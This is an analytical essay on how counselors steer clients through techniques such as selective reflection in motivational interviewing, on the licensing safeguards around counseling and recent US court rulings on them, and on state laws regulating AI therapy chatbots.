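# Professional Safeguards in Counseling and Their Equivalents for AI Coaching

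## How counselors influence clients, and the safeguards around them

Counseling is conversation, usually paid, in which a trained person helps someone with problems involving their feelings, behavior or decisions. Psychotherapy treats mental disorders by psychological means, mostly talking. The two overlap, and many practitioners do both, sometimes with the same client. The professional rules are also similar, so "counselor" can refer to either. Every US state requires a license for at least some of this work, and many other countries have similar laws.

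A coach helps people reach goals, such as a promotion or a marathon, and does not claim to treat a disorder. Coaches usually do not need a license. Bodies such as the International Coaching Federation issue credentials and hold their members to an ethics code, but membership is voluntary, and a coach who loses it can generally keep seeing clients.

An AI coach is an automated conversational system that someone uses to change habits, feelings or decisions, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. General-purpose chatbots therefore count. Zainab Iftikhar, who led the research described in Brown University's *New study* (2025), notes that people instruct these chatbots to act as cognitive behavioral therapists and share the instructions on TikTok and Instagram. Many consumer mental health chatbots are themselves general-purpose models with an added prompt.

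Iftikhar names accountability as the key difference between human therapists and AI systems. That seems right for licensed therapists, but less so for human coaches, who mostly work without a licensing board, required supervision or anyone scoring their sessions. An AI coach may not look unusually unregulated compared with an ordinary human coach. Licensed counseling is the more useful comparison because it has safeguards with a record to examine.

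Those safeguards would have to limit directive influence, in which a helper steers a client toward a particular belief, goal or action. This influence can be open, as when a counselor tells a client to leave a job. It is much harder to spot when it works through what the helper chooses to notice and reinforce.

### Steering without advice

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a good example of subtler influence because its teachers are quite frank about steering clients. It began in addiction counseling, and the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick wrote its standard textbook. An MI counselor draws out the client's own reasons for change and avoids arguing for it. Reviews have found that MI works for substance use, and *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* describes the effects as small to moderate and variable.

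A client may be unsure about cutting down on drinking when the helper has already decided that the client should stop. In motivational interviewing (MI), a client who has reasons both for and against change is called ambivalent. Statements in favor of change are change talk, and statements against it are sustain talk. *Engagement With Motivational Interviewing and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Components* records that people using an automated online alcohol program typed plenty of both, such as "I know I am drinking too much" (change talk) and "I look forward to drinking" (sustain talk). A remark that somebody else wanted the participant to quit did not count as change talk, because the reason has to be the speaker's own.

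*Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* describes a coding system that sorts these statements by whether they express desire, ability, reasons, need, readiness or commitment, and scores the strength of each from +5 to −5.

Suppose the client says that the drinking has got out of hand but that the evening drink is the best part of the day. The helper can reflect either half by restating it in slightly different words. "It's more than you'd like" invites the client to say more about the harm, while "You'd miss it" invites more about the pleasure. Both replies are accurate, and neither contains any advice. But a helper who picks the first kind forty times in an hour will have spent the hour helping the client build the case for drinking less. According to MI, this should matter because people are more likely to be persuaded by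 what they hear themselves say. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* places this hypothesis at the center of the method.

In *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of motivational interviewing (MI) for veterinary practice, Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026) place the method between two other styles. A directing practitioner sets the agenda and pushes toward solutions, while a following practitioner goes wherever the client goes. MI is "guiding", with a direction that is supposed to come from the client's goals. The reviewers call its structure deliberately directional and write that the ethical question is "how consciously it is exercised and toward what ends."

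Their worked cases show how this influence can go wrong. A veterinarian whose pay depends on revenue may, without quite meaning to, respond more warmly to every remark that favors the more expensive treatment, and the conversation will still look collaborative. A clumsy counselor may also shift a client's attention, without either of them noticing, by always reflecting the two sides of the client's ambivalence in the same order.

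Against all this, Gates and colleagues rely mainly on what MI trainers call its spirit: partnership, acceptance, compassion and empowerment. When the practitioner's preference and the client's differ, the practitioner should follow the client or openly admit the mismatch (with an exception where an animal's welfare is at stake). For the helper in the drinking case, admitting the mismatch would mean saying, "I think you should stop altogether." This is good advice, but it leaves practitioners as the only check on their own steering.

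### How much does selective reflection do?

*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* provides the clearest numbers on the immediate effect. Researchers coded 66 recorded sessions in which five therapists talked with 14 patients with schizophrenia about taking their medication, then calculated how often each kind of therapist remark came directly before each kind of patient remark.

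| Therapist's remark | Next remark favors medication | Next remark is against it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the side favoring medication | 74% | 2% | 24% |
| Reflects the side against it | 5% | 67% | 29% |
| Asks about the side favoring medication | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| Asks about the side against it | 8% | 58% | 35% |
| Reflects both sides | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| Affirms, supports, asks permission or stresses the patient's control | 6% | 4% | 90% |

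The last row surprised the researchers because the friendly, autonomy-supporting remarks that MI encourages hardly shifted clients' talk toward or away from change. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* reports the same pattern among clients with substance use problems. Questions and reflections aimed at change brought out change talk, but the general category of MI-consistent remarks did not (odds ratio 1.02, where 1 means no difference). An older analysis of 97 brief alcohol interventions in an emergency department found more change talk after MI-consistent remarks, though coding schemes don't all define that category the same way.

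These sequences come from ordinary sessions, and they overstate the therapist's influence by an unknown amount. A therapist can usually reflect a reason for taking medication only if the patient has just given one, and a patient already on that subject will often stay on it, so some of the 74% would have happened even if the therapist had only nodded.

The evidence on whether this talk then changes behavior is messier. In *The long view of meta-analysis*, Molly Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017) pooled 36 primary studies with 3,025 participants. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* reports that, in this analysis, MI methods were associated with much more change talk, as the theory predicts, but also with more sustain talk, which it does not predict. Advising, confronting and directing were associated only with more sustain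 talk. The amount of change talk did not predict clients' later behavior, but its share of all talk for and against change did. More sustain talk was associated with somewhat worse outcomes.

Sustain talk may predict outcomes better than change talk does. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* concludes from a trial of counseling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, that reducing sustain talk matters more than stimulating change talk. In 54 recorded interviews with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs, statements of not wanting or not being able to change came up less than once every five minutes, yet they strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. Voicing doubts may itself make change less likely, or people with poor prospects may simply voice more doubts. If voicing doubts does have an effect, a helper could influence a client as much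 by not responding to "I look forward to drinking" as by pursuing "I know I am drinking too much". Anyone checking for influence would then have to look for statements the helper left unanswered.

Change talk is also poor evidence of consent. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* notes that pressure or guilt can produce it, just as a willing decision can. A client who says "I need to stop" may be agreeing with the helper to end an uncomfortable silence. Willing and pressured statements look the same in the client's file, where the helper can truthfully write that the client expressed a need to stop.

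None of this seems to require a human helper. In the online alcohol program, 83% of 410 participants typed at least one piece of change talk, and participants averaged 12.3 pieces of change talk and 4.1 of sustain talk. People who sign up for an alcohol program presumably lean toward change already, which would explain some of the imbalance. But written exercises were enough to get people to argue for change in their own words.

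### Influence in non-directive therapy

Counselors who use motivational interviewing (MI) steer clients deliberately, while Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centered therapy in the 1940s, intended not to. *The conceptual framework for the therapeutic approach used in phase 3 trials* explains that Rogers used "nondirective" to mean that a therapist should supply the conditions for growth, such as safety and acceptance, and leave the direction to the client. If Rogers's approach turned out to steer clients too, it would be hard to think of a style of helping that doesn't.

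*The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* recounts the "hm-hm" experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, in which experimental psychologists murmured approval after certain kinds of remarks, which changed both the form and the content of what people said. Critics soon applied the result to Rogers.

Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, tested the idea on Rogers's own recordings in *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966). Raters scored excerpts from one long and successful case. They rated the client's behavior on nine scales, including insight, focus on problems and similarity to Rogers's way of speaking, and rated Rogers's replies for empathy, warmth and directiveness. If Rogers accepted everything equally, the two sets of scores should have been unrelated. But for five of the nine client behaviors, Rogers's replies varied with how much of the behavior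 the client had just shown. Truax also predicted that the behaviors Rogers responded to selectively would increase over the course of therapy, while the others would not change. Seven of the nine behaviors fit this prediction.

Truax's famous result comes from a single client, and a client who is recovering will tend to show more insight whatever the therapist does. The reinforced behaviors were also ways of talking about oneself, which are quite different from decisions such as quitting drinking or leaving a marriage. Another weakness of the verbal conditioning studies of the period was that experimenters decided beforehand what counted as a reward, regardless of who gave or received it. Truax partly answers that objection by checking for change over time, since a reinforcer is by definition whatever makes a behavior more frequent.

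A reader of Rogers's transcripts could easily miss how selective his warmth was. *Development of the therapeutic language coding system (SICOLENTE)* later coded the language of Rogers and two other well-known therapists, Albert Ellis and Fritz Perls. Rogers stood out for offering support, and Perls introduced new information more often. Counting Rogers's opinions and suggestions would not reveal the selectivity, which Truax found by looking at what came just before Rogers's warm responses.

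### Do clients take on their therapist's values?

Counselors could also steer clients more slowly, by influencing what they care about. In a 1987 survey of 319 American psychotherapists, 89% said that their own values directly influenced therapy. Rebecca Magill's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Values and Personality in Therapeutic Alliance* (2016), collects the rather limited research on how this affects clients.

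In the study closest to the question, Kelly and Strupp (1992) used a standard questionnaire, the Rokeach Value Survey, to measure whether patients' values moved toward their therapist's, and compared that movement with how well therapy had gone. Movement toward the therapist correlated with improvement at r = 0.45, which is sizable for this field, but only when the therapist rated the improvement, not when patients or an independent clinician did. Therapists may simply see patients who adopt their outlook as having improved. By the independent clinician's ratings, the patients who improved most were those whose values were moderately similar to their therapist's.

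Most other studies measure similarity in values rather than movement. In 1985, Arizmendi and colleagues assessed the values of 45 outpatients and 22 therapists before treatment. Clinicians reported better results for pairs who differed more on social ascendance and achievement, and for pairs who were more similar on humanistic and philosophical concerns. Magill analyzed 75 patient-therapist pairs in treatment for depression and found that similar values were associated with a better working relationship at six months, but did not find that similarity improved symptoms through that relationship. *Values in Psychotherapy*, a review of the field, concludes that good outcomes are associated with values that are similar but not identical.

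So there is little evidence that clients end up with their therapist's values. It is easier to accept that a therapist's values affect which problems get attention, which goals the pair sets and what counts as progress. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* makes this point before turning to the values of language models that people might use in mental health care. In the drinking case, the helper has set the goal before the client has said anything, based on the belief that abstinence is better than moderation.

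### Six safeguards and a test

Licensed counseling surrounds this kind of work with six main safeguards, which act at different moments.

| Safeguard | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| License and scope of practice | A public licensing board decides who may practice and which activities the license allows. | Before the session |
| Clinical supervision | A more senior practitioner regularly reviews a counselor's cases and can correct the work. | Mostly after a session and before the next |
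| Fidelity scoring | A trained rater scores a recorded session against a manual, such as the MITI for motivational interviewing. | After the session |
| Duty to refer | A counselor who lacks the competence, or whose help is not working, must send the client to someone else. | During the work, or before it starts |
| Boundary rules | These keep the counselor's other roles and interests out of the relationship, and the same codes forbid pressing the counselor's own values on a client. | Before and during the session |
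| Complaints and discipline | A client can report a counselor to the board or sue, and the counselor can lose the license. | After the session |

All six safeguards protect clients from something, but it is less clear whether they protect clients from steering by their counselors. A safeguard limits steering only if its rule addresses it, someone sees it happen, and there are consequences.

The drinking case shows how easily one of the answers can be no. Boards enforce a strict rule against going into business with a client, but a helper can obey it while reflecting only the remarks that favor stopping. A supervisor who would object to those reflections may never learn of them if the supervisor relies on the helper's own summary, in which the helper will report that the client has decided to stop. A rater with the recording could hear what happened, but if the rater works for a research trial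 and the score goes into a dataset rather than back to the helper, the helper will do the same thing with the next client.

A measure in an AI system is a workable equivalent of a safeguard if it does the same job, which is to set a standard for steering, detect breaches, and correct or stop them. The standard is hard to write. A ban on selective reflection would outlaw motivational interviewing, which helps people, and given Truax's findings it might outlaw Rogers's methods as well. The standard would have to depend on where the goal came from. In the example, the client came in unsure about cutting down, and the helper decided on stopping.

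## What a counseling license controls

Licensing boards mostly check training and character. The rules on what a counselor may urge a client to do are fewer and vaguer, and US states have had less freedom to write them since March 2026.

### Getting and keeping a license

Licensing requirements vary a little between US states, but Washington, D.C., is a fair example. In *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the city's rules while deciding a challenge to them. Applicants need a master's degree from an accredited program, at least 60 semester hours of graduate work in counseling or related subjects, two years of supervised counseling and a passing score on a national exam. They must be 18 or older and cannot have a conviction related to the occupation or a license that another state has suspended or revoked. Counselors licensed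 elsewhere can apply "by endorsement", which is less demanding but still requires them to document years of independent practice and 3,500 hours of counseling, 200 of them supervised.

An applicant who privately believes that every heavy drinker should quit could meet all of these requirements. The exam may well include a question about imposing one's values on clients, but the applicant will know the expected answer. A senior practitioner is responsible for the applicant's work with real clients only during the supervised years, and may depend on what the applicant reports.

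The license comes with a scope of practice, which in D.C. covers interviewing and testing people to diagnose them, and helping them develop in almost any part of life, including their careers and spiritual lives. The scope keeps counselors out of other professions' work, such as prescribing drugs, but it does little to restrict what the counseling aims for. A D.C. license authorizes "determining treatment goals and objectives", and the definition does not require those goals to be the client's.

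Licenses typically expire after a year or two. Renewal usually requires a fee and some hours of continuing education, often including a few on ethics. It doesn't usually involve anyone listening to a counselor's session. Between renewals, boards mostly wait for complaints, which can end in a fine, probation or loss of the license.

### Protecting a title or an activity

A licensing law can be a title act, which reserves a job title for license holders, or a practice act, which reserves the work itself. D.C. has both. Its title act stops unlicensed people from calling themselves a "licensed professional counselor", though anyone may use the plain word "counselor". Its practice act makes unlicensed counseling a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The city's board told Elizabeth Brokamp, the Virginia counselor who brought the case, that she would need a D.C. license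 to treat residents by video, even if she told them she didn't have one and called her work only "counseling".

Practice acts have exceptions because almost everyone gives counsel at times. D.C. exempts people, such as clergy and family caregivers, who do not present themselves as practicing a health occupation. Licensing laws generally do not cover coaches, for a similar reason.

In the United Kingdom, anyone can legally call themselves a counsellor or a psychotherapist and start seeing clients. The law reserves some related titles, including "clinical psychologist", "counselling psychologist" and "art therapist". Many counsellors join a voluntary body such as the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, which sets training standards, hears complaints and expects its members to have supervision for as long as they practice. Employers often require membership, but a counsellor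 in private practice can keep seeing clients under the same title after being expelled.

Something similar can happen in the United States. A lobbyist's letter in the D.C. case described a New York psychiatrist who lost his license in the 1970s for sexual relationships with patients and reportedly went on working as a "psychotherapist". The judge, Timothy Kelly, was not persuaded, because D.C. also lets anyone use generic labels. He seems to have overlooked that a practice act forbids the unlicensed work whatever the practitioner calls it. Under a title act alone, the psychiatrist would have had to change little more than his title.

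### Do stricter requirements reduce misconduct?

The evidence is thin. The most direct test is a doctoral dissertation by Doolan (2018), *Ethical Accountability of Licensed Professional Counselors*. Doolan scored each US state on its education and experience requirements, then checked whether states with higher requirements had fewer disciplinary violations and actions against licensed professional counselors. The data came from the American Counseling Association, the Center for Public Integrity and state government databases.

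Most of the requirements had no significant association with either outcome. The one exception was requiring a degree from a program accredited by CACREP, the main US accreditor of counseling courses. States with this requirement reported more violations and more disciplinary actions.

States that emphasize accreditation may also pursue complaints harder or keep better records, which is a likelier explanation for this result than accredited degrees making counselors behave worse. The main weakness of the design is that misconduct enters the data only after somebody has noticed it and a board has acted, so a state with badly behaved counselors and an inactive board would appear to have little misconduct. With only 50 states to compare, the study could also easily miss a modest benefit, and because it tested several requirements, one odd result might be chance. A study that followed the same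 states before and after they raised their requirements would be more convincing.

Doolan compared stricter licensing with looser licensing, not with having no license. The D.C. lawsuit bears more directly on that question. After a long period for gathering evidence, the city could not identify any poor care or unethical conduct by unlicensed counselors there. When D.C. adopted its practice act, its own officials had testified that they had no information suggesting a danger to the public. New York's legislature had collected claims about the harm that untrained or unscrupulous practitioners do, but the parts that reached Judge Kelly were letters from the American Counseling Association and a lobbyist.

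I would be wrong to treat this silence as proof that licenses do nothing.

Where unlicensed practice is a crime, there are few unlicensed counselors to study, and a client harmed by one may not know where to report it. Better records of misconduct also wouldn't reveal much about steering, because a client who has been persuaded to adopt the counselor's view will usually think the counseling went well.

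### What a licensed counselor may urge

Counselors must obey conduct rules to keep their licenses, and some of these rules concern influence. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson collected examples in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Georgia requires professionals to make every reasonable effort to promote a client's "welfare, autonomy and best interests". Colorado forbids "undue influence" and requires therapists to follow the standards that professional associations generally recognize.

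It is unclear how rules against undue influence would apply to the counselor who reflects only a client's reasons to stop drinking. The counselor could argue that motivational interviewing is a well-regarded method and that stopping is in the client's interests. A licensing board would have to decide how much influence is undue, probably without a recording of the sessions.

Legislators occasionally write far more specific rules. In 2019 Colorado barred licensed counselors from practicing conversion therapy with minors. The law covered any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behavior or reduce attraction to people of the same sex. It expressly allowed counseling that offers acceptance and support for "identity exploration", as well as help for someone undergoing gender transition. About half the states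 had similar bans.

### Chiles v. Salazar

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, challenged the ban before the state had enforced it against her. She said under oath that she starts without predetermined goals, asks clients about theirs and does not impose her values. Some of her young clients are content with their sexuality and want help with family or social problems. Others want to reduce unwanted attractions or feel more at ease with their bodies. Chiles said she tries to help each of them reach their own goal. She uses only conversation, and she did not object to the state banning physical methods.

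If that account is accurate, Chiles follows the client, as the usual advice on steering recommends. The Court did not check that account against any actual session. Conversion therapy can look very different. Jackson's dissent describes Mathew Shurka, whose therapist told him as a child that being gay was a mental illness and that he could never be happy unless he was cured. His therapists later told him to avoid speaking to his mother, and he barely spoke to her for three years.

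Two lower courts refused to block the law while the case continued. They reasoned that Colorado was regulating professional conduct and restricting speech only incidentally, so the ban needed only a rational basis. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed, 8–1.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, reasoned that all Chiles does is talk, and that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. He also argued that the law restricted her viewpoint as well as her subject. She could help a gay teenager accept being gay but had to refuse if the same teenager asked for help to change. The Court regards viewpoint restrictions as the worst kind of speech regulation. It had also already declined to give professionals' speech weaker protection than anyone else's, in a 2018 case about pregnancy clinics.

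Gorsuch accepted that states may sometimes restrict speech when regulating conduct, but he read this exception narrowly. It covers restrictions on speech closely tied to a separate illegal act, such as offering contraband for sale, and laws unrelated to the speaker's message, such as a ban on outdoor fires applied to someone burning a flag. Colorado's law fit neither category. What Chiles's clients wanted to do was legal, and the state conceded that a life coach could lawfully give them the same advice.

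Colorado also argued that states have always policed substandard care, through licensing, informed-consent rules and malpractice suits. Gorsuch answered that informed-consent rules accompany physical procedures and that malpractice suits require proof of injury. He found no long tradition of licensing counselors, since the first state bill to do so apparently dates from 1976. He added that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with the qualifications for entering a profession, and that a state's interest in those qualifications "does not automatically entail a right to dictate a professional's point of view."

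His best argument, I think, is historical.

American psychiatrists officially classified homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. Under Colorado's theory, a state could then have forbidden counselors to affirm their gay clients, and the courts would probably have allowed it.

The Court sent the case back without striking down the ban. *Colorado lawmakers approve new definition of ‘conversion therapy’ after Supreme Court ruling* (Toomer, 2026) reports that the lower court must now apply strict scrutiny. Under that test, the state must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which governments rarely manage to do.

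### Could a neutral rule against steering survive?

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote separately about laws that restrict what counselors discuss without taking a side. She wrote that the opposite of Colorado's ban, a law against therapy that affirms a young person's orientation or identity, would fail for the same reason. She considered a viewpoint-neutral law a harder case because it might carry little risk that the government was suppressing ideas it disliked. Kagan suggested that courts might then relax their scrutiny, but she did not resolve the question.

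In the drinking example, a law that allowed counseling toward abstinence but banned counseling toward moderation would take a side, even when the client wanted to drink less rather than stop. A law that barred counselors from choosing either goal for the client would be neutral, at least on paper. It would also be much closer to a rule about directive influence, because it would depend on who chose the goal.

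Jackson doubted that neutral rules of this kind exist in health care. She argued that a state bases a standard of care on its view about what works, so enforcing the standard means enforcing that view. She wrote that nobody would object if a state stopped a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less. Even a rule about a client's "best interests" requires a board to decide what the therapist should have said. Kagan replied that quite a few of the rules Jackson listed as endangered were neutral. Jackson's list includes Colorado's ban on undue influence.

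The rule "Do not exert undue influence" is neutral between abstinence and moderation, but its enforcement could still depend on which one a counselor pushed for. Board members who think a client is drinking dangerously will probably be more forgiving of a counselor who pushed for abstinence than of one who pushed for moderation.

Jackson also disputed the majority's account of licensing. In her view, licensing has always both limited who may practice and held those people to a standard of care. She would have treated the ban as ordinary regulation of a treatment delivered through speech, and she pointed to the professional consensus that conversion therapy does not work and can cause depression and suicidal thoughts. Chiles could still have praised the therapy in public, or even to a client, as long as she did not provide it to minors. Jackson warned that the decision might make talk therapy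 "effectively unregulatable". That goes further than the majority did, but her description of licensing seems more complete than Gorsuch's, because the conduct rules she lists are conditions of keeping a license and several have no obvious connection with qualifications.

The Colorado General Assembly soon tried a different wording. Its *House Bill 26-1322* targets licensed professionals who seek to "direct a patient toward a predetermined" orientation or identity, whichever one that is. It still covers efforts to reduce attraction to people of a particular sex or gender. The governor signed it on June 1 (Wilson, 2026, *Colorado governor signs bill allowing people to sue for damages*). The new law lets former clients sue, and its sponsors say it also preserves the ban for minors by clarifying the definition.

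The word "predetermined" makes this an unusually direct attempt to outlaw steering clients. According to Toomer, lawmakers amended the bill so that therapists could support clients exploring their sexuality or gender without pushing them toward a set outcome. It is less clear how the law applies when a client arrives with an outcome already chosen, as Chiles says some of hers do. If a client's own goal counts as predetermined, the law still restricts some goals more than others, and Chiles could make much the same complaint again.

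Law360's *Case Challenging Ban On 'Conversion Therapy' Reopened* reports that a federal judge has partly revived a family therapist's challenge to Washington State's conversion therapy ban. WMUK's *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban* (2026) reports that Michigan has agreed not to enforce its own ban.

### The challenge to licensing itself

Chiles accepted that Colorado could require her to have a license. Brokamp argues that the requirement itself can violate the First Amendment when the work consists of talking. She has a doctorate in counselor education and treats anxiety, depression and trauma by video from Virginia. She sued New York and D.C. for the right to see clients there without a local license.

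A federal appeals court ruled for New York, finding that the state's law served public mental health and that its definitions and exemptions kept it from unduly burdening speech, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

In D.C., by contrast, Judge Kelly ruled for Brokamp on June 24, 2026, relying on *Chiles* for the point that talk therapy is speech. He did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because he thought the law failed intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass. The city had to show that its requirement advanced an important interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. It failed the first part because it had no evidence of real harm from unlicensed counselors. It failed the second because it could have accepted Virginia licenses instead. D.C. was already willing to do that if Virginia did the same, which made it difficult to argue that clients'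 safety required further checks on Brokamp.

The ruling covers only Brokamp, who is highly qualified and already holds a license, so it does not help someone who has neither training nor a license. She also did not challenge D.C.'s title act. Her lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, argue more broadly that the First Amendment forbids licensing requirements for any occupation that consists of speech, as the magazine Reason reported on November 24, 2026. If courts agreed, American counseling would start to resemble the British system, in which the state can reserve certain titles but anyone can do the work.

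D.C.'s appeal was still pending on that date. After winning, Brokamp told a local station that she would not yet feel comfortable accepting a client from the city (WTOP, *Virginia counselor wins a D.C. licensing case based on free speech*, 2026).

A license requirement is easier to defend than Colorado's ban because it applies to counselors regardless of what they want to say. On August 31, 2026, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a local license to treat patients there by video. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that the judges relied on a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine. Counseling has no such history of regulation if Gorsuch is right about 1976, so D.C. may need better evidence that its requirement protects anyone.

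## Licensing law applied to AI systems

No US state licenses software to practice counseling, but since 2025 about ten states have passed laws on AI systems that do similar work. The strictest laws reserve therapy for human professionals, while others only prohibit companies from presenting a chatbot as a therapist. Utah permits mental health chatbots and regulates them.

### Reserving therapy for people

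Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services that "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. The word "improve" could cover many products that are not usually considered therapy.

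Under Illinois law, licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The law's first example of such a conversation is interacting with clients to understand or reflect their thoughts, emotions or experiences, so a counselor cannot delegate reflection to a chatbot. The law does not limit how selectively counselors themselves reflect what clients say.

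Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont passed similar bans in 2026. Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Maine Legislature, 2026) on April 13. Testimony to the Maine Legislature described the bill's target as the AI therapy apps available to anyone in an app store. A psychologist quoted in the Sun Journal objected to the bill's limits on professionals, arguing that psychologists already had an ethics code and that more restrictions could worsen staff shortages.

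The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) is looser. It covers services that diagnose or treat, and omits the word "improve". It also seems to let a therapist's established patients talk with an AI system if they consent. The therapist must then exercise clinical judgment and reasonable oversight, but is not responsible for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs." If the chatbot reflects back only a patient's reasons to stop drinking, the act does not hold the therapist responsible for those replies or give the vendor any duties concerning them.

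Vermont distinguishes between people and software more than between licensed and unlicensed helpers. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets companies offer mental health services through a "mental health professional", a term that includes psychotherapists without a license. The act describes these services as working through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", where a decision means a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. A company might argue that its chatbot only talks and makes no such determinations. Courts may reject that argument, since the act's stated purpose is to protect people from psychological harm, including suicide, by keeping AI from delivering these services independently.

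### Restricting what companies claim

Tennessee's law bars developers and deployers from advertising or representing that an AI system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (quoted in LexBlog, 2026). It works like a title act for software, because a company can still offer the same conversations under a different description.

Nevada restricts claims too, but it also restricts the systems themselves. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), a company may not suggest that its system can provide professional mental health care, or let an avatar call itself a therapist or counselor. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. This second rule resembles a practice act. It probably does not cover general-purpose chatbots, because their makers did not program them specifically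 for therapy, even though many people use them for it.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment before anyone has weighed the consequences. This concern is fair where human therapists are scarce, but it assumes that the products work.

Colorado's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) mainly restricts therapists, who may not let an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client unless the therapist takes part in real time. It also limits what companies selling directly to the public may claim. They may not represent that a system provides psychotherapy, imply that its output is equivalent to a licensed professional's, or promise something like a therapist's confidentiality.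 The bill as introduced would have barred anyone except a regulated professional from offering psychotherapy, according to the General Assembly's summary of that version, but the enacted text does not contain that ban.

Representative Gretchen Rydin, one of the sponsors, nevertheless described the law as prohibiting AI from independently providing therapy, in a statement quoted by Digital Health Insights (2026). Her description is accurate for a therapist's own patients, but for everyone else it better describes the bill as introduced than the act that passed.

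### Utah's conditions for chatbots

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) require a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before a person first uses it, again after a week's absence, and whenever the person asks. The law also limits advertising and the sale of users' data.

If the state accuses a company of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing law, the company can defend itself by showing that it filed a suitable written policy with the state's Division of Professional Licensing and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot, how users can report harmful conversations, and how the company puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit. It must also describe testing, before release and "regularly thereafter", to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than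 therapy with a licensed therapist.

The law sets no passing score for the tests, and nobody has good figures on how often licensed therapists press goals on their clients, so a company would have to choose its own comparison. The Division receives the policy and can charge a fee, but the law does not require it to approve the policy or repeat the tests. Reviews may be internal. Under the law, meeting these requirements does not make a chatbot a licensed therapist.

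### Why the counts differ

| State | Main rule for companies | In force | Enforcement | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A licensed person must conduct therapy | August 1, 2025 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Maine | A licensed person must provide therapy | July 2026 | Unfair trade practices law | Set by that law |
| Rhode Island | A licensed person must conduct therapy | June 22, 2026 | Executive Office of Health and Human Services investigates | None stated for this rule |
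| Vermont | A human professional must provide mental health services | June 17, 2026 | Attorney general and private lawsuits | Set by consumer protection law |
| Nevada | No claims of professional care, and no systems specifically programmed to provide it | July 1, 2025 | State health division | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Tennessee | No claims that AI is a qualified professional | July 1, 2026 | Consumer protection law and private lawsuits | $5,000 per violation |
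| Colorado | No claims that AI provides psychotherapy | August 12, 2026 | Consumer protection law | Set by that law |
| Utah | Disclosure, with limits on advertising and data sales | May 7, 2025 | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation |

The Tennessee penalty comes from BillTrack50 (2026), a bill-tracking service. The law firm Orrick's tracker, *Rhode Island*, likewise lists no specific penalty for that state's AI provisions but describes an injunction or loss of a license as likely. The threat of losing a license matters to a therapist but not to a software company, which doesn't have one.

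*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists every state in the table except Utah. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) covers the same seven, five with new laws plus Illinois and Nevada. Ruder's list counts Colorado and Tennessee as bans, although companies in both states can offer the conversations if they avoid the forbidden claims.

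The list should be longer if it counts laws restricting what chatbots may claim about themselves. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* includes Idaho, which in April 2026 also barred chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Its map also shows Utah, because it counts enacted laws about therapy chatbots rather than bans. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* adds Nebraska, where a chatbot may not present itself as designed to provide professional mental health care.

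A stricter count would include only states that bar a company from offering AI therapy even if it describes the product honestly. Those are Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont, plus Nevada for systems specially programmed to provide therapy.

Becker's gives January 1, 2027 as the date for Rhode Island's therapy law, but Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) shows that this date is for a separate law on companion chatbots.

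California's legislature also passed Senate Bill 903, which would bar AI from providing or advertising therapy and set standards for professionals who use AI. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla, the bill's author, presented the shortage as a reason people turn to chatbots, but it also raises the question of what those people would use after a ban.

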